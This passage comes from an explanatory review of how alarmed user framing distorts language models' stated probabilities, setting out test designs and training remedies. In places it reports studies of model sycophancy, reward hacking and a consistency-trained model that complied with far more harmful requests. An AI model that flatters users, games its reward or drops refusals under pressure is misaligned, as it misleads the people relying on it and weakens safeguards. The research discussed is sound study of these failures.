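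A model's confidence in its advice is no substitute for a probability either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each recommendation. They gave a high rating 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they had underestimated. A word such as "unlikely" is also no substitute, and it can mislead by alarming readers as well as by reassuring them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* points out that "recovery is unlikely" can leave a reader gloomier than the model's own estimate warrants.

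Some developers try to remove the influence of tone by telling the model to ignore it. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a model reads two patients' messages and decides which is more urgent. They tell the model to judge the medical content and not the tone, and add that "health anxiety is not medically urgent". The rule makes sense for a doctor's inbox, where moving a frightened patient up the list makes someone else wait. But it also discards any information the worry carries, though less is lost when the message comes with a medical record, as many in the benchmark do.

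The benchmark can't show whether the instruction works, because every model received it and Gatto and colleagues did not vary the tone of the messages. Most of the correct answers are also based on clinicians' advice. For posts on a medical forum and real messages to a hospital, another model read the clinician's reply and classed the patient as most urgent if the clinician had recommended emergency care. If a patient's panic made some of those clinicians more cautious, the answer key already includes the effect of tone that the instruction is meant to exclude.

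## How to test for stability under framing and response to evidence

A model that answers 5% to every question has no framing gap, but it also doesn't respond to evidence. It gives the same number to the parent of a child with a cold and the parent of a child with meningitis. To account for this, the experiments in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) remove relevant evidence as well as adding irrelevant text.

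A good response to evidence is not enough either. Suppose alarmed wording triples the odds in every answer a model gives, but new evidence always moves the answer by exactly the right amount. Frightened users would still get inflated probabilities.

### The two measures

With L(p) for the log-odds of a probability p, the framing gap is the difference between two wordings of the same facts:

framing gap = L(alarmed answer) − L(calm answer)

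The evidence response compares two sets of facts in the same wording:

evidence response = L(answer with the evidence) − L(answer without it)

The evidence response should equal ln K, where K is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not. Suppose a blood test comes back positive for 80% of feverish children who have an emergency and 8% of those who do not. K is then 10, so a positive result should raise the log-odds of an emergency by ln 10, or about 2.30.

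The right value for the framing gap is zero, or whatever increase the user's alarm justifies as evidence.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A researcher writes four messages about the feverish child. Two list only the symptoms, and two add the positive blood test. In each pair, one message is calm and the other adds that the parent is shaking with fear. The researcher sends each message many times and averages the answers.

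| | Calm | Alarmed | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only (weak evidence) | 5% | 9% | 0.63 |
| Symptoms and positive test (strong evidence) | 30% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Evidence response | 2.10 | 1.99 | |

In the calm messages, the model slightly underreacts to the test. A tenfold increase in the odds should have raised its probability from 5% to 34.5%, but it rose only to 30%. That is an increase of 2.10 in the natural log of the odds, or 91% of the correct 2.30. In the alarmed messages, the increase is 86% of the correct amount.

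Alarm multiplies the odds by about 1.9 when the evidence is weak and 1.7 when it is strong. The model therefore treats the parent's fear as evidence about a quarter as strong as the blood test. As the evidence gets stronger, the effect of alarm shrinks a little in log-odds, although it seems to grow in percentage points, from 4 to 12.

The two framing gaps differ by 0.11, and so do the two evidence responses. These differences are always equal because both are calculated from the same four log-odds. If alarm makes a model less sensitive to evidence, its framing gap must fall as the evidence gets stronger. A researcher who tests only one level of evidence cannot detect this change.

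A model can do well on both measures and still be wrong. If it answers 50% without the test and 91% with it, whatever the parent's tone, it has no framing gap and an almost perfect evidence response. But if only 5% of such children have an emergency, before taking the test into account, both answers are far too high. Comparing some answers with real outcomes would reveal the error.

### Games with an exact answer

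The hardest part of testing a model's response to evidence is knowing how far the evidence should move its stated probability. Games of chance avoid this problem because Bayes' rule gives the exact probability.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used two urns. A share p of the chips in one urn is red, and the same share of the chips in the other is blue. A participant draws a chip from one of them and reports its colour, telling the truth with probability q. A report of a red chip should raise the log-odds of the mostly red urn by

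ln [ (1 − p + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1)) ]

With p at 70% and q at 80%, this is ln(62/38), or 0.49. A model that gave the two urns equal probability should move to 62%, or to 70% if it had seen the red chip itself.

Arnold and colleagues kept the report the same and changed only the description of the participant. Some descriptions mentioned race or age, and others mentioned placebo traits, such as being left-handed. The models had to estimate how truthful the participant was. An estimate of 50% makes the report worthless, because a red report is then equally likely from either urn. In one comparison, a model treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant, in 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and in 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy.

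Replacing "left-handed" with "terrified" in this experiment would turn it into a test of alarm with a known answer. Researchers should calculate the evidence response separately for each tone, because a model that ignored whatever frightened people reported could have a small average framing gap but would have an evidence response close to zero in the alarmed messages.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to evidence that arrives bit by bit. In the simplest task, a model sees the flips of a biased coin one at a time and gives the probability that the next flip is heads. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct answer after h heads in t flips is (1 + h)/(2 + t), so seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 67%. Among the seven open models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the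 larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A larger model can therefore respond more strongly to evidence and still be further from the correct answer.

When a test has many pieces of evidence of different strengths, researchers can plot the observed changes in log-odds against the correct ones and fit a line. A slope of 1 means the changes are the right size on average, and a slope of 0 means the changes don't depend on the evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used this method on Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. The slope for beliefs read from the model's internal activations was about 1 in early rounds and fell below 1 later. The paper also reports the correlation between observed and correct changes, which is a weaker test because a model whose log-odds always change by a tenth of the correct amount has a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.1.

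Good results in such games may not carry over to questions about a child's fever, because a capable model can recognise the urn problem and apply the formula. The games are most useful for finding models that fail even when the calculation is easy.

### Bayes' rule applied to the model's own numbers

Most real questions have no known K. Atwell and colleagues' BASIL gets around this by asking the model for its own estimates of how likely the evidence is. For an event X and a piece of evidence E, the model gives its probability of X, its probability of E if X is true and its probability of E if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives the answer that these numbers imply once E is known:

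P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Atwell and colleagues compared this figure with the probability the model stated when asked directly. They then added the user's opinion to the prompt and checked whether the difference grew. The questions were about how a partly finished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find a behaviour acceptable.

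The models were inconsistent even without an opinion in the prompt. The typical difference (the root mean square) was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 45 for Mistral 7B. An effect of tone could be hard to see among errors this large.

Adding the user's opinion left GPT-4o-mini's overall error almost unchanged, at 18 points, but this average is misleading because it combines two opposite effects. When the model had overreacted to the evidence and then moved further towards the user's opinion, its error grew by 10 points. When it had underreacted, moving towards the user's opinion reduced its error by 10 points. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since an answer that is already too high must get worse if it rises further.

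The same could happen with alarm. In the worked example, the model's answer under the calm framing was 30% when it should have been 34.5%. If alarm had raised the answer to 35%, the error would have almost disappeared, although the parent's fear had nothing to do with the blood test. Reporting the framing gap next to the error helps readers avoid mistaking this for better judgement.

BASIL's consistency check also cannot detect a model whose estimates are all wrong in a consistent way. For example, a model that always answers 5% passes perfectly, because putting 5% in for all three of its estimates gives P* = 5%. If alarm also changes the probability the model gives the evidence, its answers under an alarmed framing can be as consistent as those under a calm one.

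The evidence also needs checking, because a model is not wrong to ignore it if it does not favour the event. GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence for two of the three tasks. Two human annotators rated only 77% of a sample from the conversation task as high quality, compared with 92% for the moral stories.

### Tests that know only the direction

It is much easier to say which way a fact should move an answer than how far. If someone sees wet ground and people with umbrellas, they will probably conclude that it has rained. If they then learn that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, they should think rain is less likely, though few people could say by how much.

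*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used 240 everyday situations, each with one sentence that makes a conclusion more likely and one that makes it less likely. It measured response to evidence as half the difference between the probabilities a model stated after the two sentences, so the starting probability cancels out. In all 15 model set-ups, the stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Jhang does not say whether these shifts are too large or too small, because nobody knows the right size.

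The experiment also compared two ways of introducing each sentence. The answers moved less after "Someone said that" than after "Here is something else you learned" in 13 of the 15 set-ups, by 2 to 9 points. Some reduction is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence than fact, but it could distort a test of alarm. If the calm message is a clinical note and the alarmed one is a parent's account, the model may respond differently because the facts are second-hand, even if it ignores the parent's fear. The same person should therefore tell the facts in both versions.

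For real events, changes in a crowd's forecasts can serve as a rough guide to how much a model should update. Jhang describes EvolveCast, a 2025 benchmark in which models gave 1,613 pairs of forecasts, one before and one after reading a news item. EvolveCast compares the models' changes with those of the community on the forecasting site Metaculus over the same period, and concludes that the models tended to update too little. The guide is only rough because the crowd may also have reacted to other news in the meantime.

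*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest published contrast between relevant and irrelevant changes. Its models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, return a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text. In one test, a model judged a factual claim from a set of sentences, and the researchers then removed a sentence that supported the claim. In another, they removed a paragraph that contained part of the answer to a question. These removals lowered the probability of the supported answer in 90% to 97% of cases, and the average drop was between 0.29 and 0.61. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed the probability by less than 0.015 on average.

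A model that always gave the same answer would fail this test, and so would a model that reacted to any change in the text. The result doesn't rule out an effect from alarmed framings, though, because the irrelevant sentences were not frightening. The average change was under 0.015, but larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and even a shift of 0.015 would raise a probability of 1% to 2.5%.

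Zhuang and colleagues also built pairs of cases that differ in a single detail that changes the correct answer. A model gets credit only if it answers both cases correctly, so a model that ignores the detail scores zero. In one example, a company's policy sends requests under a legal hold to a human reviewer, but makes an exception for very small exports. The largest model that can reason before answering got 86.9% of pairs right with reasoning and 48.0% without it. A similar design would work for alarm. Both cases in a pair would describe an equally frightened parent, but one symptom would differ, so that only one of the children needs urgent care.

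### Evidence that arrives during a conversation

Patients rarely give all the facts in one message. BayesBench includes a medical test in which a simulated patient reveals one fact per turn. Samanta and colleagues divided each of 100 cases into five to eight facts, and a language model labelled every fact as alarming, neutral or reassuring. The same facts were described by one of four kinds of patient: one who reported accurately, one who played symptoms down, one who had settled on a diagnosis found online, or a hypochondriac. The instructions for the hypochondriac begin "You're scared." After each turn, the tested model divided its probability among four levels of urgency, from routine to emergency.

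This design has most of what a test of alarm needs, because it varies tone and evidence separately. Alarming facts raised the models' urgency ratings more than neutral or reassuring ones did, and important facts had larger effects than minor ones. The best models recognised the patient's style, giving the right one a probability of about 80%. Several models rated urgency better when told which style they had recognised, so they had not been making full use of what they could tell about the patient.

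The results are less informative about the effect of fear. Samanta and colleagues report how accurate the ratings were for each style, which does not show whether fear raised or lowered the urgency. The hypochondriac's wording also changes how severe the symptoms sound, as well as the tone. The simulated patient was not allowed to invent symptoms but was told to use words such as "excruciating", and excruciating pain is a more worrying symptom than pain. A model that rates this patient as more urgent may be responding correctly to the description.

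Even when the patient's account was accurate, the models misclassified 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases, often as emergencies. For five of the seven models, talking with the patient instead of just reading the facts lowered the probability of choosing the right urgency level by 0.05 to 0.17. Researchers should therefore use the same conversational format for calm and alarmed messages.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic failure, in which models rely too heavily on the patient's main complaint and fail to take other evidence into account. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read conversations between an emergency nurse and a patient and rated the urgency from 1 to 5. The researchers stopped each conversation at five points and asked for a rating each time. They used 425 simulated conversations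 based on hospital records and 50 written by clinicians.

The scores measure agreement with the correct ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Given a patient's complete record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. In the conversations, they scored lower and barely improved after the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint. Deleting those turns changed the scores by up to 0.21, while deleting later ones made almost no difference. When the models and three clinicians could choose when to give a rating, the clinicians mostly waited longer. They scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on 50 conversations, while the best model scored 0.30.

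Claude and GPT could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, so they had not simply overlooked the later facts. But in the four open models, the probability of the correct rating fell as the conversation went on, by a geometric average factor of 2 to 6. More evidence moved their answers in the wrong direction, as it sometimes did in OptimismBench.

A model that relies mostly on the opening message could appear unaffected by alarm. If a researcher adds panic to the patient's fifth message and the rating does not change, it may be that nothing in that message affects the rating. The researcher can check this by adding a fact in the same place that should clearly change the rating. Researchers should also try putting the panic in the opening message.

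### Checking that only the tone has changed

The alarmed version of a message must not add facts about the event. For example, "I've never seen her like this" adds a fact about the child, while "I'm terrified" only changes the tone. Experimenters can check this by asking people who don't know the purpose of the experiment to list the facts in each version, then discarding any pair whose lists differ. Doctors could also estimate the risk from the two lists. The test should also include questions like the nervous flyer's, where fear carries no information about the risk.

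Each alarmed message needs a calm control of about the same length, because any added text can change an answer. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that minimal context with no relevant information changed how models guessed a person's gender. In the experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, anxious and neutral texts had similar effects on bias. If an alarmed paragraph raises the log-odds by 0.6 and a calm paragraph about the weather raises them by 0.5, only 0.1 is due to the alarm.

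A reassuring version helps to interpret any remaining shift. If alarmed wording raises the answer and reassuring wording lowers it, the model is following the user's mood. If both raise it, the cause is probably something they share, such as emotional language. A plain paraphrase is also useful, and *Framing Matters* (2026) uses one to measure how often a model's decisions change when only the wording changes.

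Everything in the prompt except the framing should stay fixed, including the order of any answer options. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* that models kept their most common answer 91% of the time when a prompt was paraphrased, but only 41% of the time when the options were reordered. An unintended format change could easily have a larger effect than fear. The gap between the two figures is also a reason to report expressed fear, assigned emotions and disaster wording separately instead of combining them into one score.

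### Repeating, averaging and missing answers

A model's answers vary from run to run, so each version needs many answers, each from a new conversation. Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. With 20 answers per version, a framing gap has a standard error of 0.16, so the gap of 0.63 in the worked example would be clear. The difference between the two gaps is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so it would be too small to detect with 20 answers per version. Testing whether alarm weakens the response to evidence on that one question would take more than 350 answers per version.

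It is usually better to spread the answers over many questions, because a result from one question may not hold for another. A test with 200 questions, two levels of evidence, four wordings and ten runs would need 16,000 answers.

The researchers should decide beforehand how to average a model's answers. If a model answers 1% half the time and 9% the other half, the mean is 5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 3.1%. Wording that made the answers more scattered without changing their mean would therefore seem to lower the probability if the researchers averaged log-odds, but not if they averaged the probabilities directly.

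The results should include both the average gap and the average absolute gap, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the first. They should also include how often the model gave no number or discarded what the user reported. In the urn experiment, when models did judge a participant's reliability, they trusted participants described as Black slightly more than those described as white, so comparing only those cases would have hidden the bias.

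### Small probabilities

Some questions should have answers below 1% or above 99%, and others should have answers near 50%. The extreme answers create a problem for log-odds, which are infinite at 0% and 100%. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment on how people update their beliefs. In that study, 99% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 96% of those from Claude were infinite, which made the planned statistical tests unusable.

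If a researcher replaces 0% with a small number, the size of the framing gap depends on the number chosen. Suppose the calm answer is 0% and the alarmed answer is 1%. The gap is 0.70 if the researcher counts 0% as 0.5%, but 2.31 if they count it as 0.1%. It is better to prevent answers of 0% by asking for a chance of "1 in N" or by allowing several decimal places, and then to report how many answers are still 0%.

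Another remedy is to ask for several estimates at once. Jhang had models give five estimates with a weight for each and took the weighted average. This reduced the share of answers at exactly 0 or 100 in all 15 set-ups, by 7 to 39 percentage points, but it also weakened most models' response to new evidence, by up to 14 points. A change that makes the framing gap easier to measure can weaken the response to evidence, which is another reason to measure both.

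### Comparing answers with outcomes

To find out whether the calm or the alarmed answers are more accurate, researchers need questions about events whose outcomes they can check. For forecasts, the outcomes should become known only after the model's training data ends, so that it cannot have memorised them. In the worked example, about 650 cases like that of the child with weak evidence would estimate the true rate with a standard error of one percentage point, which is enough to tell whether 5% or 9% was the better answer.

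To test whether a model makes good use of real fear, researchers need messages from real people whose outcomes are known, such as calls to a medical helpline. They could rewrite each message in a calm tone with the same facts and ask the model for a probability from each version. If the probabilities from the original messages score better under a proper scoring rule, the callers' fear made the model more accurate, and if those from the calm versions score better, the fear made it less accurate.

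## Training and prompting for stable, responsive probabilities

Developers can use proper scoring rules to train a model as well as test it, but nobody appears to have used one to train a model on frightened users' questions. Most other remedies are also untested on such questions. The case for each remedy therefore depends on how it works and on results from related problems.

### Training on a scoring rule

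Models that reason before answering usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q with each answer and included a Brier score in the reward:

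reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is correct and −0.81 if it is wrong.

A model does best on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true probability. An answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is never below 0 and rises with p. The model therefore can't gain by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of zero, which earns exactly 0. Under the log score it sometimes could, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn −0.19 on average, less than a deliberately wrong one.

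Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of the paragraphs, so the right confidence depended on how much evidence was left. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. This error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% for the first model and 63.0% for the second. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the first model's calibration error rose to 0.21, which was still less than half the second model's 0.46.

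Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier score directly to token probabilities. Before a model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability P(i) to each whole number i from 0 to 100. The training minimises

loss = Σ P(i) × (c − i/100)²

The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole number nearest to the answer's true chance of being correct. The average calibration error over five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for a Qwen model.

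A model that learned this perfectly would write the same number on every run, which would make framing gaps much easier to measure. But it would also write 0% for an event with a 0.3% chance, because 0 is the nearest whole number. Developers would need a finer scale to use this method for rare disasters.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their reward penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and a mismatch between the two confidences when the answer is right. Compared with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, this lowered the calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.20 to 0.16 for one Qwen model and from 0.22 to 0.17 for another. However, with the extra penalties, a model no longer earns the most reward by stating its true confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 0.5, a model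 that is right half the time would do best by stating 44%. This may help offset overconfidence about test answers, but a model trained this way to forecast emergencies would learn to understate the risk.

All three methods train a model's confidence in its own answers, not the probability it gives a future event. A model that forecasts a given event can't choose an easier one, which closes the loophole and lets developers use the log score. The log score weights errors in small probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does, so it would push the model harder to correct a risk estimate that an alarmed framing had inflated.

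### Fear as a cue in the training data

A scoring rule rewards a model for using anything that predicts the outcome, including the user's tone. Suppose a developer trains a model on medical messages with known outcomes, and among messages that report the same symptoms, 3% of the frightened ones and 1% of the calm ones concern real emergencies. The best-scoring answers are then 3% for the frightened messages and 1% for the calm ones, so training will teach the model a framing gap of 1.12 in log-odds.

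That gap is correct for new messages from similar people. But the model might also state a higher probability for a nervous flyer, whose fear is unrelated to the engines. If the training messages came from a forum for people with health anxiety, fear might be less common in real emergencies, and the model would learn to lower its probability when a user panics. It could then state too low a probability to a frightened parent whose child is seriously ill.

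Damani, Li, Lee and their colleagues used trivia and maths questions, which contain hardly any alarmed language. Training on these questions does not reward a model for changing how it responds to alarm, so its overall calibration could improve a lot while the framing gap stayed the same.

Training on a scoring rule can remove the gap only if tone varies independently of outcome in the data. A developer could write a calm and an alarmed version of every message and attach the same outcome to both. The best answer would then depend only on the facts, because fear would no longer predict the outcome. However, the model would also lose whatever it could have learned from real users' fear. As a compromise, the developer could use paired versions for topics on which the user can have no special knowledge, such as plane crashes, and original messages for symptoms the user has seen.

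Emotional wording can affect a model's confidence during training without affecting its accuracy. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after further training on 15,000 examples. In one set-up, average confidence in correct answers was 0.66 with emotional framing and 0.81 at baseline, while accuracy was nearly the same (0.555 and 0.552). Confidence in wrong answers was lower by about the same amount, so the model's confidence was hardly any better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

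### Training for the same answer in both tones

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond alike to prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways. It requires pairs of prompts but no data on whether the predicted events happened. In the simplest method, developers record the model's answer to a clean prompt and train it to give the same answer to an altered version. For alarm, they would record the model's answer to the calm parent, say 1%, and train it to answer 1% to the panicked parent too.

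Another method matches activations. The model reads both prompts, and training reduces the average squared distance between the activations on the words they share:

loss = average of ‖h(altered) − h(clean)‖²

Both methods keep the response to the clean prompt fixed as the target. If both answers could change, the model could make them agree perfectly by answering 5% to every prompt.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared output matching with three kinds of activation matching. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, matching activations in one part of the network cut a measure of sycophancy to 4% of its original level. But the best method depended on the problem, and their test of emotional behaviour gave the opposite result.

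In that test, a user rejects the model's answers in a neutral tone for up to 20 turns, and a second model rates how frustrated the replies sound on a scale from 0 to 10. Output matching reduced the average rating on maths puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54. All three kinds of activation matching made extreme cases more common than before training. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this is because the frustration develops in the replies, whereas activation matching compares only the prompts.

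The same may be true of alarm, since steering towards fear in Zhou's experiment had its effect mostly through the damage report. Developers may therefore need to train on the reasoning as well as the prompt.

Output matching had a serious side effect. After the training against frustration, the Gemma model complied with 87% of harmful requests in a separate test, up from 49%. The training seems to have taught it to keep responding calmly and helpfully under pressure, even when it should have refused. A model trained to ignore panic might similarly miss signs that a user needs urgent help. Developers could reduce this risk by matching only the stated probability, so that the rest of the reply can still comfort a frightened parent or tell them whom to call.

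### Agreement on a wrong answer

If a model's calm answer is wrong, training it to give the same answer under alarmed framings repeats the error there. Suppose the true risk is 4% and the model gives calm parents 1% and panicked parents 5%. After consistency training, it gives both groups 1%. This removes the framing gap but leaves the panicked parents with a less accurate answer.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this problem on models they had deliberately given bad habits. They applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. The training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 63% of runs, but reduced sycophancy in only 25%. On average, output matching raised sycophancy by 10 percentage points and activation matching by 19.

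Sycophancy is probably harder to remove than reward hacking because it is a stable behavior. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems in much the same way every time, so training them to be more consistent reinforced the behavior. The models that hacked their rewards did so in many different ways, which consistency training could disrupt.

Most of the increase in sycophancy after consistency training came from raw models that Africa and Mani had made sycophantic. For Llama models that had already been through post-training, the average change was close to zero. Earlier researchers had found that the same methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary assistants, whose answers to clean prompts are mostly sound. The result therefore does not mean that consistency training usually makes assistants more sycophantic. It does suggest checking a model's answers to calm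 prompts against outcomes before using them as training targets for alarmed prompts.

Developers could also train a model towards the majority answer across several wordings of a question, rather than treating its answer to the calm wording as correct. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) do this in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, using 4 to 15 wordings of each question and skipping questions where no answer has a majority. Across 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6 percentage points, and a measure of accuracy also rose on most of them. Agreement also improved on wordings the model had not seen in training, which matters because nobody can list every alarmed wording.

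A model could be trained to state the median of the probabilities it gives for calm, alarmed, reassuring and plainly paraphrased versions of a question, so that an unusual answer to one wording would have little influence. But the median can also be wrong, for instance if every version mentions meningitis and the word alone inflates the estimate. Hejabi and colleagues tested only neutral rewordings and tasks with fixed labels.

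### Combining accuracy and stability

A scoring rule keeps answers tied to outcomes but may leave a framing gap, while consistency training closes the gap but may spread an error. Developers could use both at once. The following objective is only a sketch, and nobody appears to have trained a model with it. For each set of facts, the model gives a probability p₁ for the calm message and p₂ for the alarmed one. Training would then minimise

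loss = S(p₁, y) + S(p₂, y) + λ [L(p₂) − L(p₁) − g]²

S is the log score, y is the outcome and L is the log-odds. The constant g is the framing gap that the user's fear justifies as evidence, and it is zero for a nervous flyer. The weight λ sets how much the framing gap matters relative to accuracy.

The penalty compares only answers to messages with the same facts. In the earlier worked example, it would compare the answers to the calm and alarmed messages that list only symptoms (5% and 9%), and separately the answers to the two that add a positive blood test (30% and 42%). It does not penalize differences between answers with and without the test, so the model can still respond to the test result.

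A model that always answers 5% shows no gap between tones, but the scoring terms would still penalise it. If 34.5% of children with a positive test have an emergency, answering 5% adds 0.42 to the expected log score for each of those messages. A model does best on both parts of the objective if it answers 5% without the test result and 34.5% with it, whatever the parent's tone. Stability and responsiveness need not conflict, and the models Zhuang and colleagues tested in *StartLux-Decision* already reacted strongly to relevant sentences and hardly at all to irrelevant ones.

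The penalty would be most useful for rare events, where outcomes give the model little to learn from but every pair of wordings still shows a gap. The answers must stay above 0% and below 100%, or the penalty becomes infinite.

The main danger is badly matched pairs. If the pain is described as "excruciating" only in the alarmed version, the penalty teaches the model to ignore a real symptom. A poorly chosen value of g can also cause errors. Setting it to zero for medical messages would teach the model to discard some of the information in the parent's fear.

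### Correcting forecasts afterwards

The closest precedent for combining these goals is a system for making related forecasts agree. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) start with a question from ForecastBench and have Claude Opus 4.7 write related ones. These include the opposite question, alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and broader and narrower versions, such as winning an election by at least 1% or by at least 5%. GPT-5.1 then searches the news and forecasts each question separately.

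A smaller Qwen model reads all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind them, then revises each forecast. Its training loss gives about equal weight to the Brier score, a penalty for inconsistency and a penalty for moving far from the original forecast. Only the original questions need known outcomes, because the related ones affect the loss through the two penalties.

The table compares this method with simpler corrections on 1,587 test questions. Inconsistency here is the squared difference between 100% and the sum of the answers to a complement pair.

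| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in complement-pair inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −89% |
| Average of ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −76% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the numbers consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Fixed rescaling away from 50% | +1.7% | +61% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

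Before correction, the probabilities stated for an event happening and not happening typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. The trained model reduced this gap to about 7 points. In the last row, GPT-5.1 satisfied every rule of probability, but its forecasts became less accurate.

When Yuan and colleagues trained without the inconsistency penalty, the Brier score was about the same, but complement-pair inconsistency fell by only 52%. The penalty made the forecasts more consistent without measurably reducing accuracy, which is encouraging for a penalty on the framing gap. Access to the reasoning mattered more for accuracy, since the model improved the Brier score by only 2.7% without it.

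Much of the gain may come from rereading the evidence rather than from comparing related questions. A version that read ten forecasts of the same question improved the Brier score by 8.9%, almost as much as the main method. Developers could adapt the system to alarmed framings by giving it forecasts from calm and alarmed versions of one message and letting it check whether the reasons behind them differ. If the alarmed forecast is higher only because its reasoning focuses on meningitis, the model could learn to discount that forecast.

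The fixed rescaling is the same √3 correction that improved the Bridgewater system's averaged forecasts. Yuan and colleagues applied it to single forecasts, where it reduced accuracy and made the probabilities of an event and its opposite less consistent. If both get 60%, for example, they total 120%. Rescaling raises each to 67% and the total to 134%.

No single rescaling curve can remove a framing gap without also erasing real differences between patients, because its only input is the stated probability. Suppose a model states 1% for a child described in a calm message and 5% for the same child described in a panicked one. To close the gap, the curve must map 1% and 5% to the same number. But the model may also state 5% for a sicker child described calmly, and the curve would then give both children the same probability. Closing every such gap would require giving everyone the same probability.

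A developer could use separate curves for calm and alarmed messages, for example by subtracting 0.55 from the log-odds whenever the user sounds frightened. In the example of the feverish child, this would remove the unjustified part of the increase. This correction works only if alarm shifts every answer by the same amount and the system can reliably recognise alarm. A correction learned from parents of feverish children could easily be wrong for nervous flyers.

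### Restating the question in neutral words

People who use a model without training it can change the prompt. For example, they can have a model rewrite the user's message in a neutral tone and then answer the rewritten version. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tested this on maths and science questions. They rewrote 900 problems in six emotional tones, keeping the numbers the same, and gave them to 18 models.

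When Dokme and colleagues rewrote problems in emotional language, accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points in most cases. Fear lowered it by 5.2 points on average, more than any other emotion except disgust. Unemotional paraphrases of about the same length made no consistent difference. The emotional effects are larger than those in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, perhaps because that study added a sentence before each problem instead of rewriting the whole problem.

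A second rewriting step then turned the emotional versions back into neutral ones without access to the originals. With these rewrites, models solved 70% of the problems they had solved in the original wording but failed in the emotional one. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because models sometimes solve a failed problem on a second attempt anyway. Average accuracy is a fairer measure. On grade-school maths, the open models' average fell from 78.6% to 73.5% with emotional wording and recovered to 77.4% with the neutral rewrites. The strongest commercial models fell from 96.5% to 94.2% and recovered only to 95.0%.

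Dokme and colleagues found that emotional language often distracted four small models from important numbers as they reasoned. This distraction accounted for 30% of the errors on emotional versions of the questions but only 4.5% of those on the originals. The study measured correct answers rather than probabilities, but if something similar happens in forecasts, alarmed wording could make models respond less to evidence, and a neutral restatement might restore their response.

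A restatement also removes any evidence in the user's tone, and it can remove facts by mistake. In *TEMPER*, about 2% of the neutral rewrites changed the problem's meaning, for instance by dropping a quantity. A rewrite that turns "I've never seen her like this" into "the child is unwell" loses a warning sign. An application could reduce this risk by showing the parent the facts it extracted and asking whether anything is missing.

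### Instructions to ignore tone

Telling a model to disregard emotion is much less reliable. Dokme and colleagues tested such an instruction on eight models. It helped two, made no difference to one and worsened the drop in accuracy for five.

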